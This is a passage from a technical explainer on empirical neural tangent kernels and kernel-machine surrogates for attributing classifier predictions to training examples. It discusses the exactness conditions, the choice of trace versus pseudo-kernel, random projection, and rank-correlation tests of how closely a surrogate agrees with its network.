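- **Skip connections.** An identity connection adds a term of lower degree to the output of the layers it bypasses.
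- **Normalization.** A normalization layer removes the effect of the scale of the weights before it. Weight decay then keeps shrinking those weights, and training never reaches a stationary point with nonzero weights there.

The derivation also depends on the loss and the optimizer. It allows a softmax in the loss but not in the network. The hinge loss has a kink where ℓ'ᵢ isn't defined, and ReLU has the same problem if a neuron is exactly at its threshold on a training input. Leaving some parameters out of the decay or adding another kind of penalty changes the stationarity equation. AdamW also changes it, because it rescales the loss gradient but not the decay term. Without any weight decay, the derivation would require dividing by zero.

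The penalty also has to pull the parameters toward zero. Plenk and colleagues instead pull them toward their initial values, which keeps a wide network lazy and leads to a similar sum, but with the initial output added and no factor of L. Ordinary weight decay removes the influence of the initial parameters. Bordelon and Pehlevan note that in the lazy limit it drives both the kernel and the output to zero, so a nontrivial solution at infinite width requires feature learning. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) develops this into a theory of wide networks whose kernels adapt to the data. In the paper's experiment, the final kernel described the network with weight decay but not without it.

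### When no final-kernel sum exists

In other cases, earlier kernels contribute to the function, as Atanasov and colleagues point out below their formula. It may then be impossible to write the final function as a weighted sum of final-kernel similarities to the training examples, whatever the weights.

One training example is enough to show this. Suppose the small network starts at a = 0 and w = (1,0), so that it outputs zero everywhere, and is trained without weight decay on the input (1,1) with label 6. Gradient flow ends at a = 2 and w = (2,1). The network now computes 4x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of the query. Under its final kernel, the similarity between the query and the training example is 10x₁ + 7x₂. The network's output is not a multiple of this similarity, and adding an offset doesn't help because both are zero at the origin. At best, regression with the final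 kernel fits the training example, which gives about 3.53x₁ + 2.47x₂.

With a single training example, K(t) is a number, so its values at different times commute and the time-integral formula is exact. The mismatch comes from k(x,t), which changes during training. At the start, it depends only on the first coordinate of the query x. The early updates made with that kernel remain part of the trained function, even though the final kernel weights the coordinates differently.

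By Euler's identity, the output of a homogeneous network of degree L is always ∇f(x;θ)·θ/L, so it is linear in the final tangent features with or without weight decay. It is guaranteed to be a kernel sum over the training examples only if θ lies in the span of their final gradients. Here θ is (2,2,1), which is not a multiple of the one training gradient, (3,2,2). Weight decay gradually removes the contributions of the initial parameters and old gradients from θ, leaving those of recent gradients, which resemble the final ones. This takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, or 20,000 for a step size of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, so many runs may stop too soon.

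Studies have often found that regression with the final kernel is close to the trained network anyway. Lauditi and colleagues say there is still no complete theory of when and why this happens. The cases above are sufficient for a good match, but they may not be the only ones.

### Checking a given network

The weight-decay case is the easiest to check because it needs only the final checkpoint, the training data and λ. First multiply all the parameters by 1.01 and see whether the outputs grow by a factor of 1.01^L. If they do, compute the gradient ρ of the full penalized loss, which would be zero at a stationary point. The network's output then differs from the formula's by exactly

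ρ·∇f(x;θ)/(Lλ).

A small ρ is not enough by itself. With L = 4 and λ = 0.0005, the division multiplies the inner product by 500.

Checking for a constant kernel requires the initial parameters as well as the final ones. One can compare the initial and final kernels on the same inputs, including some from outside the training set, since k(x,t) has to stay constant too. The scale-only case requires checkpoints from throughout training. One can divide each kernel matrix by its overall size and plot how the normalized matrix changes alongside the loss. The normalized matrix should settle while the outputs are still small compared with the labels, and only the overall size should change after that.

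The choice of measure matters. Atanasov and colleagues compared networks with very different amounts of feature learning. The change in the normalized kernel and the centered kernel alignment, a common measure of how similar two kernel matrices are, hardly varied among these networks. Only a few directions in the kernel mattered for their task, and these measures average over all directions. A more sensitive measure was the alignment of the kernel K with the labels y on test data, yᵀKy/(‖y‖² Tr K), where Tr K is the sum of the diagonal entries of K. But this single number can stay the same while other parts of the kernel change, so it is safer to look at both kinds of measure.

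A more direct test is to run kernel regression without a penalty, using the kernels from several checkpoints after the kernel's shape seems to have settled. If only the scale is changing, the predictions on new inputs should be the same at each checkpoint and should match the final network's. The test needs new inputs because any invertible kernel matrix can exactly reproduce the outputs on the training inputs.

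## Building the surrogate from one checkpoint

Most trained classifiers meet none of the conditions that guarantee a match between the network and a sum over its final kernel. One can still compute that kernel, fit new weights to it, and test how well the resulting kernel machine agrees with the network. Engel and colleagues do this for image and text classifiers, and call their surrogate a kernel general linear model (kGLM). Building it requires only the training set and the checkpoint whose predictions it is meant to explain.

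### The procedure

Suppose there are N training examples and C classes. For an input x, the network computes one score f_c(x;θ) per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Building and using the surrogate takes four steps:

1. For every training example xᵢ and every class c, compute the gradient g_c(xᵢ) = ∇f_c(xᵢ;θ) at the checkpoint.
2. Combine the gradients into a kernel κ that gives one similarity for each pair of inputs, and fill in the N × N table κ(X,X).
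3. Fit the model kGLM(x) = Wκ(x,X) + b to the training labels by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. Here κ(x,X) is the list of similarities between x and the N training examples, W has one row per class and one column per training example, and b has one offset per class.
4. For a new input x, compute its gradients and its N similarities. The attribution of training example xᵢ for class c is then

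A_c(x,xᵢ) = W_{c,i} κ(x,xᵢ) + b_c/N.

Adding these up over the training set gives

Σᵢ A_c(x,xᵢ) = Σᵢ W_{c,i} κ(x,xᵢ) + b_c = kGLM(x)_c,

which is the surrogate's score for class c. For example, take four training images with weights 2, 1, −1.5 and −1 for the class "dog", similarities 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the query, and an offset of 0.4. Each image gets a share of 0.1 from the offset, so the attributions are 1.7, 0.6, −0.2 and 0. They add up to 2.1, the surrogate's score for "dog".

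This holds for any W and b, but the attributions add up to the *network's* score only if that score is a weighted sum of the similarities. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) makes this point for kernel machines without an offset.

Tsai and colleagues also argue for attributions that multiply a weight by a similarity. They prove that only attributions of this form satisfy five axioms, one of which requires that an example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other prediction. The share b_c/N doesn't fit the form, because it gives every training example the same credit whether or not it resembles the query. If the offset is large, it seems better to report it separately.

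The softmax creates a further ambiguity because it depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same number to W_{c,i} for every class c changes all of example i's attributions but none of the surrogate's probabilities. The added number cancels when we subtract the example's attribution for "cat" from its attribution for "dog", so this difference is a safer basis for explaining why the surrogate gives one class a higher probability than the other.

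The surrogate uses gradients of the class scores. Several other attribution methods use gradients of the loss, which require a label for the query, but Engel and colleagues also wanted to explain predictions on unlabeled inputs.

### From a block of similarities to a single number

With C outputs, the eNTK compares two inputs through a C × C block of numbers:

K_{cc'}(xᵢ,xⱼ) = g_c(xᵢ)·g_{c'}(xⱼ)

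The formula printed in the paper has xᵢ in both gradients, which is a misprint. Each entry measures how much a small step that raises the score of class c' at xⱼ also changes the score of class c at xᵢ. For the whole training set, these blocks form an NC × NC matrix. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so the matrix has 500,000 rows. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, put its size at over 1.8 terabytes, compared with about 18 gigabytes for a matrix with one entry per pair of images.

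The trace kernel (trNTK) keeps only the diagonal of each block, where the two classes match, and adds it up:

κ(xᵢ,xⱼ) = Σ_c g_c(xᵢ)·g_c(xⱼ) / (s(xᵢ)s(xⱼ)), with s(x) = √(Σ_c ‖g_c(x)‖²)

This amounts to joining each input's C gradients into one long vector and taking the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. It discards the entries that link different classes. It also discards the differences between the diagonal entries, so two images have the same similarity for every class, and only the weights W can distinguish the classes.

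The pseudo-kernel (pNTK) adds up the class scores before taking the gradient:

κ(xᵢ,xⱼ) = (1/C) (Σ_c g_c(xᵢ))·(Σ_c g_c(xⱼ))

Multiplying this out gives the sum of all C² entries of the block, divided by C. It takes less compute because each input needs one gradient instead of C. But entries of opposite sign can cancel, and entries that link different classes count as much as those that link a class to itself.

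The trace kernel and the pseudo-kernel can disagree completely. Consider a two-class network whose gradients at x are (1,0) for the first class and (0,1) for the second, and whose gradients at x' are swapped. Raising the first class's score at x then raises only the second class's score at x'. The trace kernel gives x and x' a similarity of 0, but the pseudo-kernel gives them 1, the same value it gives x and itself. If the gradients are instead (1,0) and (−1,0) at both inputs, the trace kernel gives 1, but the pseudo-kernel gives 0 because the gradients sum to zero.

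Training can reduce the earlier layers' contribution to a classifier's pseudo-kernel. For each example, the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores add up to zero, because the predicted probabilities and the label probabilities both add up to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks it. When that sum is zero, a decomposition by Mohamadi and colleagues implies that the earlier layers contribute nothing, so the pseudo-kernel is just the inner product of the last layer's inputs, plus a constant if the layer has biases.

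The theoretical support for the pseudo-kernel applies to networks before training. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, in a randomly initialized ReLU network of width n, the relative difference between a full block and the pseudo-kernel times the identity matrix shrinks as 1/√n. In their experiments on trained networks, the blocks were often far from diagonal.

Mohamadi and colleagues ran kernel regression with both kernels on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared the outputs on 500 others. Surprisingly, after 50 epochs (passes through the training data), the difference between the outputs had almost vanished, although the kernels had moved apart. The researchers have no explanation for this. The result is encouraging for predictions, but kernels that give similar predictions can still give different attributions.

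### Cosine normalization

Dividing by s(xᵢ)s(xⱼ) gives every input a similarity of 1 with itself. Tangent kernels don't usually include this step. Engel and colleagues add it partly to prevent training examples with very large gradients from dominating the kernel.

Normalization discards the lengths of the gradients. This matters little for the training examples, because the fit can compensate by rescaling W_{c,i}. It is a bigger problem for the query, because the gradient length s(x) differs from query to query while the weights are fixed. Suppose the unnormalized kernel reproduces the network exactly, with weights αᵢ for class c and no offset. Using the weights αᵢs(xᵢ) with the normalized kernel then gives f_c(x)/s(x) instead of f_c(x). The class with the highest score stays the same, but the probabilities change. If two classes have scores of 4 and 2 and s(x) is 2, the probability of the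 first class drops from 0.88 to 0.73.

Normalization can therefore break an exact match between the surrogate and the network. In practice, though, few classifiers have an exact match, and in Engel and colleagues' experiments the normalized trace kernel followed the networks more closely than the unnormalized one.

### Random projection

The gradients are also hard to store. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million parameters, the gradients for ten classes and 50,000 images take up roughly 22 terabytes at four bytes per number.

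Engel and colleagues shorten each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix R, a method they adapted from the attribution method *TRAK* (2023). R has m rows and one column per parameter, with entries drawn independently from either a standard normal distribution or +1 and −1 with equal probability. Multiplying by R turns each gradient into m numbers, each a random weighted sum of the gradient's entries. For two gradients g and g', the average of (Rg)·(Rg') over the random draws is m(g·g'), and normalization cancels the factor m. All their experiments use m = 10,240, which reduces the gradients from 22 terabytes to about 20 gigabytes.

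Projection loses some precision. For two orthogonal gradients, the estimated cosine is typically off by about 1/√m, or 0.01, regardless of how many parameters the network has. When Engel and colleagues compared the projected and exact trace kernels, large errors were rare, and the frequency of errors fell roughly exponentially with their size, though they know of no proof that it should.

The projected pseudo-kernel also has a limited rank. It represents each image with 10,240 numbers, so its kernel matrix for 50,000 images has rank at most 10,240. Regression with this matrix can't reproduce arbitrary labels, even without a regularization penalty. The projected trace kernel keeps ten projected gradients per image, which raises the limit to 102,400. That is more than the number of images, so it doesn't restrict the rank.

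### Kernels built from activations

Engel and colleagues also test two kernels that need no gradients. The last-layer kernel, which they call the conjugate kernel, is the cosine between the lists of numbers that enter the last layer for two inputs. If h(x) is this list for input x and the score of class c is w_c·h(x), then the gradient of that score with respect to w_c is h(x). The inner product h(x)·h(x') is therefore one component of the unnormalized trace kernel, and the last-layer kernel omits the other components.

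A last-layer kernel can match the network's scores exactly without capturing how changing the earlier layers for one image would affect another. The scores are linear in h(x), the output of those earlier layers, apart from a bias. In ResNet18, h(x) has 512 entries, and the 50,000 training images can easily span all 512 dimensions. If they do, an unnormalized last-layer kernel with suitable weights and offsets reproduces the scores exactly on every possible input. But its similarities compare only the outputs of the earlier layers, so they don't measure the effects of changing those layers.

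The embedding kernel adds up the inner products of activations from many layers and normalizes the total. The user must choose which layers to include. For ResNet18, Engel and colleagues used the outputs of convolutions, normalization layers and whole blocks, among others. For the text model BERT-base, they also included the query, key and value layers inside the attention mechanism. Unlike the tangent kernel, the embedding kernel leaves out each neuron's effect on the output, so two images can count as similar because of features that barely influence the class scores.

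### What the weights measure

The loss and the penalty determine what it means for a training example to have a large weight. Tsai and colleagues analyze the standard kernel fit, which adds a penalty proportional to αᵀκ(X,X)α, where α is the list of weights for one output. Each weight is then proportional to minus the derivative of the loss at that example, evaluated at the surrogate's own output. (If the kernel matrix isn't invertible, other weights give the same function.) This has different consequences for the three usual models:

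- In ridge regression, the weight is proportional to the target minus the surrogate's prediction. Examples that the surrogate fits poorly get large weights.
- In logistic regression, it is proportional to the label (1 for the class in question, 0 otherwise) minus the surrogate's probability. Members of the class get positive weights and all other examples get negative ones, and the weights are close to zero where the surrogate is confident and correct.
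- In a support vector machine, examples that the surrogate classifies correctly by a sufficient margin get a weight of exactly zero. The sum may then have far fewer terms, though this comes from the loss function and is no evidence that the network relied on only a few examples.

Engel and colleagues use logistic regression for their main results, but not quite in this standard form. They fit it with SGDClassifier, from the software library scikit-learn, treating each row of κ(X,X) as an ordinary list of N features. SGDClassifier handles multiple classes by fitting a separate yes-or-no classifier for each one, and by default it penalizes ‖W‖² directly. With such a penalty, of strength λ/2 on the summed loss, the best weights satisfy

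W_{c,i} = (1/λ) Σⱼ κ(xᵢ,xⱼ) rⱼ,

where rⱼ is the label minus the surrogate's probability for example j. The weight of xᵢ thus depends on the remaining errors at all the examples that resemble it. An example that the surrogate fits perfectly can still have a large weight because the surrogate fits similar examples badly. It would be a mistake to interpret W_{c,i} as a measure of how hard example i was to learn.

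The weights can also be computed directly from the network, without fitting. Tsai and colleagues consider setting each training example's weight to the negative derivative of the network's loss at that example. For a homogeneous network at a stationary point with weight decay, the weighted kernel sum then equals the network's output up to the constant factor 1/(Lλ), provided the kernel includes the links between classes. For other networks, the sum is not guaranteed to resemble the output.

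### True labels or the network's outputs

Engel and colleagues fit the surrogate to the true labels rather than the network's outputs, so it depends on the network only through the kernel. It shows what a kernel machine using this network's measure of similarity would learn from the same data. Any agreement between the two is informative because the surrogate wasn't trained to match the network.

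Tsai and colleagues instead fit the surrogate to the network's outputs on the training inputs. They look for the weighted sum of similarities that best imitates the network, including any mistakes it makes on those inputs.

Fitting the surrogate to the labels instead of the network's outputs can change its predictions a great deal. In the earlier kernel ridge regression example, fitting the small network's kernel to the labels 3 and 2 gave a prediction of 3 for the query (1,1), whereas the network outputs 1. The network's outputs on the training inputs x1 and x2 are 1 and 0. Fitting the kernel to these outputs without a penalty gives weights of ½ and 0. The query's similarity to x1 is 2, so the prediction is ½ × 2 = 1, which matches the network.

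That network had never been trained on the labels. After training, the two kinds of targets are usually much closer, but they still differ because a label gives only the correct class, while the network's outputs also show how confident it is and which wrong classes score highest.

Engel and colleagues found that fitting the surrogate to the network's outputs mostly gave a worse match on test data than fitting it to the true labels, even though fitting to the outputs aims directly for a match. They speculate that the true labels help because the surrogate and the network then solve the same optimization problem.

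### The offset

With a zero offset, the score depends only on the similarities. The kGLM instead learns a constant offset for each class, which can account for some classes being more common than others.

Another option is to start from what the network computed before training. Mohamadi and colleagues use kernel regression of this form:

prediction at x = f_0(x) + κ(x,X) κ(X,X)⁻¹ (y − f_0(X))

Here f_0 is the network's initial output, and the sum over training examples accounts only for the change from f_0 during training. For their two-class CIFAR-10 networks, Engel and colleagues subtracted the initial output from the network's output, which they say led to a modest improvement.

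The checkpoint being explained can also serve as the offset, with f replacing f_0 in the formula. The sum then describes how further training on the remaining errors would change the network if the kernel stayed fixed. If the network already fits its targets perfectly, the errors and all the attributions are zero, so the surrogate matches the network exactly but explains nothing about it. Close agreement therefore means little unless the offset is also reported.

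### Computing costs and current tools

Engel and colleagues give these computing times on a single A100 graphics processor:

| Network and data | Trace kernel | Projected trace kernel | Projected pseudo-kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 389 hours | 1.12 hours | 7.4 minutes |
| BERT-base, CoLA | 1,200 hours | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 22-layer image network, CIFAR-10 with planted triggers | 50 hours | 9.3 minutes | 1 minute |

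(CoLA is a set of about 9,500 training sentences with labels for whether each is grammatical.)

The gap between the first two columns probably overstates how much arithmetic projection saves. Comparing every pair of inputs with the exact trace kernel takes about N²Cp multiplications, where p is the number of parameters. Projecting the gradients takes about NCmp, and comparing them afterward adds little. The ratio is N/m, so projection should make ResNet18 about five times faster and BERT-base no faster, but the measured speedups are about 350 and 3,300 times.

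Much of the difference must come from the implementation. Engel and colleagues computed the exact kernel for ResNet18 and BERT-base one layer at a time, which they now consider suboptimal. They didn't do this for the third network, and an appendix gives 8 hours instead of 50. The memory saving doesn't depend on the implementation.

They recommend the projected trace kernel when there are few classes. The computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of outputs, so the projected pseudo-kernel may be the only practical choice for models with very many outputs, such as language models that score every word in a vocabulary.

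Georgiev, Engel and colleagues (2023) published code in *pnnl/projection_ntk* that computes both projected kernels for image and text models. PNNL, the US national laboratory that produced the code, no longer expects to support its earlier library, torchNTK, and refers users to the tangent-kernel functions in PyTorch's functorch.

Other methods avoid storing the kernel. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) describes how to multiply the eNTK by a vector without forming the matrix or keeping all the gradients in memory. Conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method for solving linear equations, needs only these products, so it can find the weights for kernel ridge regression. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) uses such products to approximate the kernel's k strongest directions in 2k steps. For language models, the paper uses gradients at the final hidden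 layer, which has far fewer outputs than the vocabulary has words.

*Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) computes the kernel for a single, randomly initialized output. It then applies the Nyström method, which approximates a large similarity table from each point's similarity to a few reference points. A random output is reasonable when the network has no trained classes, but using one for a trained classifier would discard what the last layer learned.

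*Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mahowald, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing computation and storage by a factor of up to about 100,000, the largest reduction so far. The method replaces the training set with a small set of synthetic images, projects the gradients, and then merges them into an even smaller set of synthetic gradients. It uses a separate kernel for each class, which preserves the differences that the trace kernel averages away, and fits the weights by ridge regression. On a ten-class image dataset, a surrogate with five synthetic gradients chose the same class as ResNet18 for 78% of test images.

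But a sum over five synthetic gradients can't attribute a prediction to individual training images, because the real images no longer appear in it. The method is useful for studying the kernel or imitating the network with little compute. Attribution requires a term for each training example, and random projection is attractive because it keeps those terms.

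## Testing whether the surrogate gives the network's outputs

The surrogate's attributions explain the network only if the two models give similar outputs. Researchers have tested this similarity in several ways, and some of their tests would miss even large differences.

### Equal average error

The easiest test is to compare the surrogate's average error on new data with the network's. Atanasov and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks to reproduce polynomials, varying the amount of training data and how lazy the networks were. For each combination, they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 random initializations. They then ran kernel regression with the final eNTKs. At a width of 1,000 neurons, the regression errors matched the networks' errors across training set sizes, for both lazy and rich networks. The theory predicts this for lazy networks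 but only partly explains it for rich ones.

The superconductor results from Kaplan and colleagues are a comparison of the same kind:

| Model | Mean error (kelvin) | Root-mean-square error (kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 | 7.20 |
| Regression with the trained kernel | 2.24 | 7.61 |
| Regression with the untrained kernel | 21.7 | 31.9 |

These errors only loosely limit how far the network and the kernel machine can disagree. If the network is off by 3 kelvin on some compound and the kernel machine by 4, their predictions differ by 1 kelvin when both err in the same direction and by 7 when they err in opposite directions. Assuming both errors cover the same compounds, the average gap between the network's predictions and the trained kernel's must lie between 0.13 and 4.35 kelvin. So the kernel machine could be almost a copy of the network, or it could differ from the network's predictions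 by twice the network's own average error.

For the untrained kernel, the average gap must be at least 19.6 kelvin. So a large difference in error proves that two models disagree, but equal errors prove agreement only if both errors are tiny.

The untrained kernel is also a weak baseline. The average transition temperature is about 17.5 kelvin, so predicting zero for every compound would give a mean error of about 17.5, less than the untrained kernel's 21.7. A large ridge penalty pushes all predictions toward zero, so a better penalty would presumably have lowered that error. Training clearly improved the kernel, but the tenfold difference in the table may exaggerate the improvement.

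Atanasov and colleagues trained networks on the same data from different random starting points. These networks had the same expected error but made somewhat different predictions, and averaging 20 of them cancelled much of this variation. With enough training data, averaging removed more than half of the squared error. When it removes half, the mean squared difference between two of the networks is as large as the mean squared error of either one, so neither would be a good surrogate for the other.

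A kernel machine can even be more accurate than its network, which counts against it as a surrogate because the two must then be making different predictions. In *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 examples from an oscillating function of ten inputs and trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. In every setting they simulated, kernel ridge regression with the final kernel had a lower average error on new data than the network.

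Schwab and colleagues stress how much kernel regression depends on a good ridge penalty. But the penalty that gives the lowest error on new data may not be the one that best reproduces the network's outputs, so anyone building a surrogate has to decide whether to choose the penalty for accuracy on new data or for agreement with the network.

They also tried keeping the network's output and using the kernel only to correct its errors. The plain kernel machine consistently did better. They suggest that the network's output is redundant once the kernel is known, which may be true for prediction but not for explanation.

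The surrogate's error may also stop matching the network's as the training set grows. Engel and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Vyas and colleagues that the errors of kernel surrogates don't scale the same way as the networks' errors.

### A critique of the infinite-width kernel

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* reports that trained networks and kernel regression had very different errors, and concludes that the equivalence between them doesn't hold well in practice. The experiments used the fixed kernels of infinitely wide networks, which don't depend on any trained parameters. The results are therefore evidence about the infinite-width theorem, but they don't show how well the eNTK of a trained checkpoint works.

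Each of 50 trials used 1,000 simulated inputs with 15 coordinates, scaled to length 1. The labels were values of a random function whose correlations followed the infinite-width tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer. Two thirds of the examples were for training and the rest for testing. The networks had 10,000 neurons per hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Network's root-mean-square error | Error with the matching tangent kernel |
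|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.063 |

The predictions of the one-layer network and its kernel must differ by a root-mean-square of at least 0.144, more than twice the kernel's error. So these wide networks did not behave as the theorem predicts. The paper also notes that adding a second hidden layer lowered the network's error by about 7% but barely changed the kernel's.

It is harder to tell which of the theorem's assumptions failed. The theorem describes training to convergence, but these networks trained for 3,000 or 6,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.002 and may have stopped before converging. Their random initial outputs may also have added error, since Atanasov and colleagues found that lazy networks predict worse unless one subtracts the initial output. The labels came from the tangent kernel, so regression with that kernel was the best possible predictor, and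 any departure from it would have made the networks less accurate.

The paper's other argument against the equivalence is weaker, because kernel regression learns from the labels whichever kernel it uses. Regression with a kernel that describes *untrained* infinitely wide networks also had an error of 0.063. According to the paper, this should be impossible if the equivalence holds, because untrained networks have learned nothing. The similar errors are better evidence that two different kernels can have almost the same average error.

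### Agreement on each input

A stricter test compares the two outputs on the same input. Atanasov and colleagues did this for their polynomial tasks by plotting the predictions of kernel regression against the network's. With the final kernel, the predictions matched the network's at widths of 177 and 1,000, for both lazy and rich networks. With the initial kernel, the predictions for the rich networks were much further off. This is good evidence that one checkpoint can be enough, though the tasks were easy. The targets were noise-free polynomials that depended on a single direction in the input, and the researchers had subtracted the initial output.

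For classifiers, Engel and colleagues use three measures. The main one is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It needs one number per test input from each model, and they use the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For every pair of test inputs, one checks whether the network and the surrogate rank the two inputs in the same order. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs, leaving out ties).

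Suppose the network gives three images probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and the surrogate gives them 0.70, 0.55 and 0.58. Two of the three pairs are in the same order, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. In general, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.78 means the network and the surrogate put 89% of pairs in the same order.

The accuracy difference is the surrogate's test accuracy minus the network's. The shared-misclassification rate is

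R = (inputs that both models put in the same wrong class) / (inputs that at least one model gets wrong).

It equals 1 if the two models make exactly the same mistakes.

Engel and colleagues fitted trace-kernel surrogates to the true labels in eight settings. They trained 100 networks for each of the two-class image tasks and four for BERT-base, and used one existing network for each remaining setting.

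| Network | Data | Network accuracy (%) | Accuracy difference (points) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Digits, two classes | 99.64 | +0.03 | 0.708 |
| Convolutional | Digits, two classes | 98.4 | −0.2 | 0.857 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10, two classes | 94.94 | −2.1 | 0.711 |
| Convolutional | Clothing, two classes | 97.95 | −2.2 | 0.882 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 93.07 | −0.28 | 0.776 |
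| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | 93.33 | −0.29 | 0.786 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 93.91 | −0.4 | 0.700 |
| BERT-base | CoLA | 83.4 | −0.1 | 0.78 |

The difference in accuracy between a surrogate and its network correlates poorly with τ. The surrogate for the clothing classifier is 2.2 points less accurate than its network but has the highest τ, while the surrogate for the fully connected digit classifier is almost exactly as accurate as its network but has one of the lowest.

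That low value may not matter much. A classifier with 99.6% accuracy probably gives most test images a probability very close to 1, and τ counts a swap between 0.9999 and 0.9998 as heavily as a swap between 0.9 and 0.2.

τ also ignores the size of the probabilities. If the surrogate in the example had given 0.60, 0.55 and 0.52, τ would be 1, although the surrogate would be far less confident than the network. Engel and colleagues reply that when τ is 1, some invertible function converts the surrogate's probabilities into the network's. They fit such functions on half of the test data and check them on the other half, leaving out inputs with probabilities too close to 1 to convert reliably.

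Some of these functions are straight lines, and others are S-shaped. A straight line only rescales the attributions and shifts their total, so they can still add up to the network's score. They can't with an S-shaped curve, because the same attribution corresponds to a large change in the network's output near the middle of the curve and almost none near its ends.

### How high is a τ of 0.7?

A τ of 0.7 is less impressive if two unrelated models can easily reach 0.5. Engel and colleagues give an example where this happens, in arguing against the more familiar Pearson correlation. Two independent models classify inputs from two equally common classes. Both are nearly always right, so their outputs are close to 0 for one class and close to 1 for the other, with a little independent noise. Their Pearson correlation is nearly 1, even though the models have only their correct classifications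 in common.

τ is 0.5 in this case. Half of all pairs contain one input from each class, and both models put these in the same order. In the other half, both inputs belong to the same class, so their order is just noise and the models agree on it half of the time. In total, the models agree on three quarters of the pairs and disagree on one quarter. When Engel and colleagues made the second model a noisy copy of the first, τ rose to 0.75.

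In this setting, τ equals ½ + ½τ′, where τ′ is the rank correlation within a class. A τ of 0.70 would correspond to a within-class correlation of only 0.40, and a τ of 0.88 to one of 0.76. By this standard, most of the scores in the table indicate moderate agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce.

But the baseline of 0.5 requires outputs that form two equal clusters, one for each class. Engel and colleagues say they compare the probability of the *correct* class, which is close to 1 for both classes in an accurate model, so most of the outputs form a single cluster. One of their ResNet18 surrogates has almost the same accuracy as the network but a τ of only 0.41, so accuracy doesn't guarantee a τ of 0.5.

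The baseline for ResNet18 is probably much lower. Its accuracy and shared-misclassification rate imply that the network and the trace-kernel surrogate both misclassify about 6% of test images and both classify about 92% correctly. The two models order any pair with one image from each group the same way. If their confidence were otherwise unrelated, τ would be about 2 × 0.06 × 0.92, or 0.11.

This figure is likely too low because some images are harder than others for any classifier. Two separately trained networks would tend to be confident about the same easy images, which would raise the τ between them even if neither was a surrogate for the other.

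One could measure the baseline by computing τ between two networks trained from different random starting points, and between one network and a surrogate built from the other's kernel. If a surrogate with the network's own kernel scored no higher, its τ would reflect what any good classifier learns from this data. Engel and colleagues had 100 networks in each of four settings, enough to do this, but they report neither comparison. Their scores are therefore evidence of agreement, but we can't tell how much of that agreement is specific to the network being explained.

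### Which kernel follows the network best

Engel and colleagues also compared several kernels on ResNet18 and BERT-base. In the table, R is the shared-misclassification rate. The "τ, outputs" columns are for surrogates fitted to the network's outputs instead of the true labels.

| Kernel | ResNet18: τ | R | τ, outputs | BERT-base: τ | R | τ, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.776 | 0.75 | 0.442 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
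| Trace, unnormalized | 0.658 | 0.65 | not given | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Projected trace | 0.737 | 0.77 | 0.444 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Projected pseudo-kernel | 0.407 | 0.71 | 0.671 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Embedding | 0.768 | 0.80 | 0.472 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Last-layer | 0.630 | 0.73 | 0.629 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.38 |

(The trace kernel's τ for BERT-base is 0.81 here and 0.78 in the paper's main results.)

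When the surrogates are fitted to the labels, the trace kernel has the highest τ for both networks, and random projection lowers its τ only slightly. The embedding kernel's τ is nearly as high for ResNet18 but not for BERT-base. The kernels rank quite differently by shared-misclassification rate. For BERT-base, the last-layer kernel has the highest rate but one of the lowest values of τ.

The rates are easier to interpret as how often the surrogate and the network choose different classes. ResNet18 gets 6.9% of test images wrong, and its trace-kernel surrogate gets 7.2% wrong. They make the same mistake on three quarters of the images that at least one of them gets wrong, so those images make up between 7.2% and 8.1% of the test set. They choose different classes on the remaining quarter, or about 2% of all test images. The projected pseudo-kernel's surrogate disagrees with the network only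 slightly more often, on 2.1% to 2.4% of test images, even though its τ is barely half as large.

For BERT-base, the same calculation gives a disagreement of about 6.5% with the trace kernel and 1.6% with the last-layer kernel. The last-layer kernel therefore follows BERT-base's decisions more closely, although the trace kernel is better at ranking sentences by the network's confidence. Engel and colleagues call the trace kernel the most consistent performer, which is fair if τ is the measure. Someone who mainly wants to explain why the network called a sentence ungrammatical might reasonably prefer the last-layer kernel because it reproduces more of the network's decisions.

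Even a 2% disagreement rate matters for the images on which the surrogate and the network disagree. One CIFAR-10 test photograph shows a horse standing in front of a trailer. ResNet18 classified it as a horse, with "truck" a close second, but the trace-kernel surrogate classified it as a truck. The attributions for that image therefore explain a classification that ResNet18 didn't make. Comparing the two outputs on a query before interpreting its attributions takes little effort, and it is still necessary when the average τ is high, because a high average doesn't show that the outputs agree on that query.

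### What a surrogate trained on labels has learned

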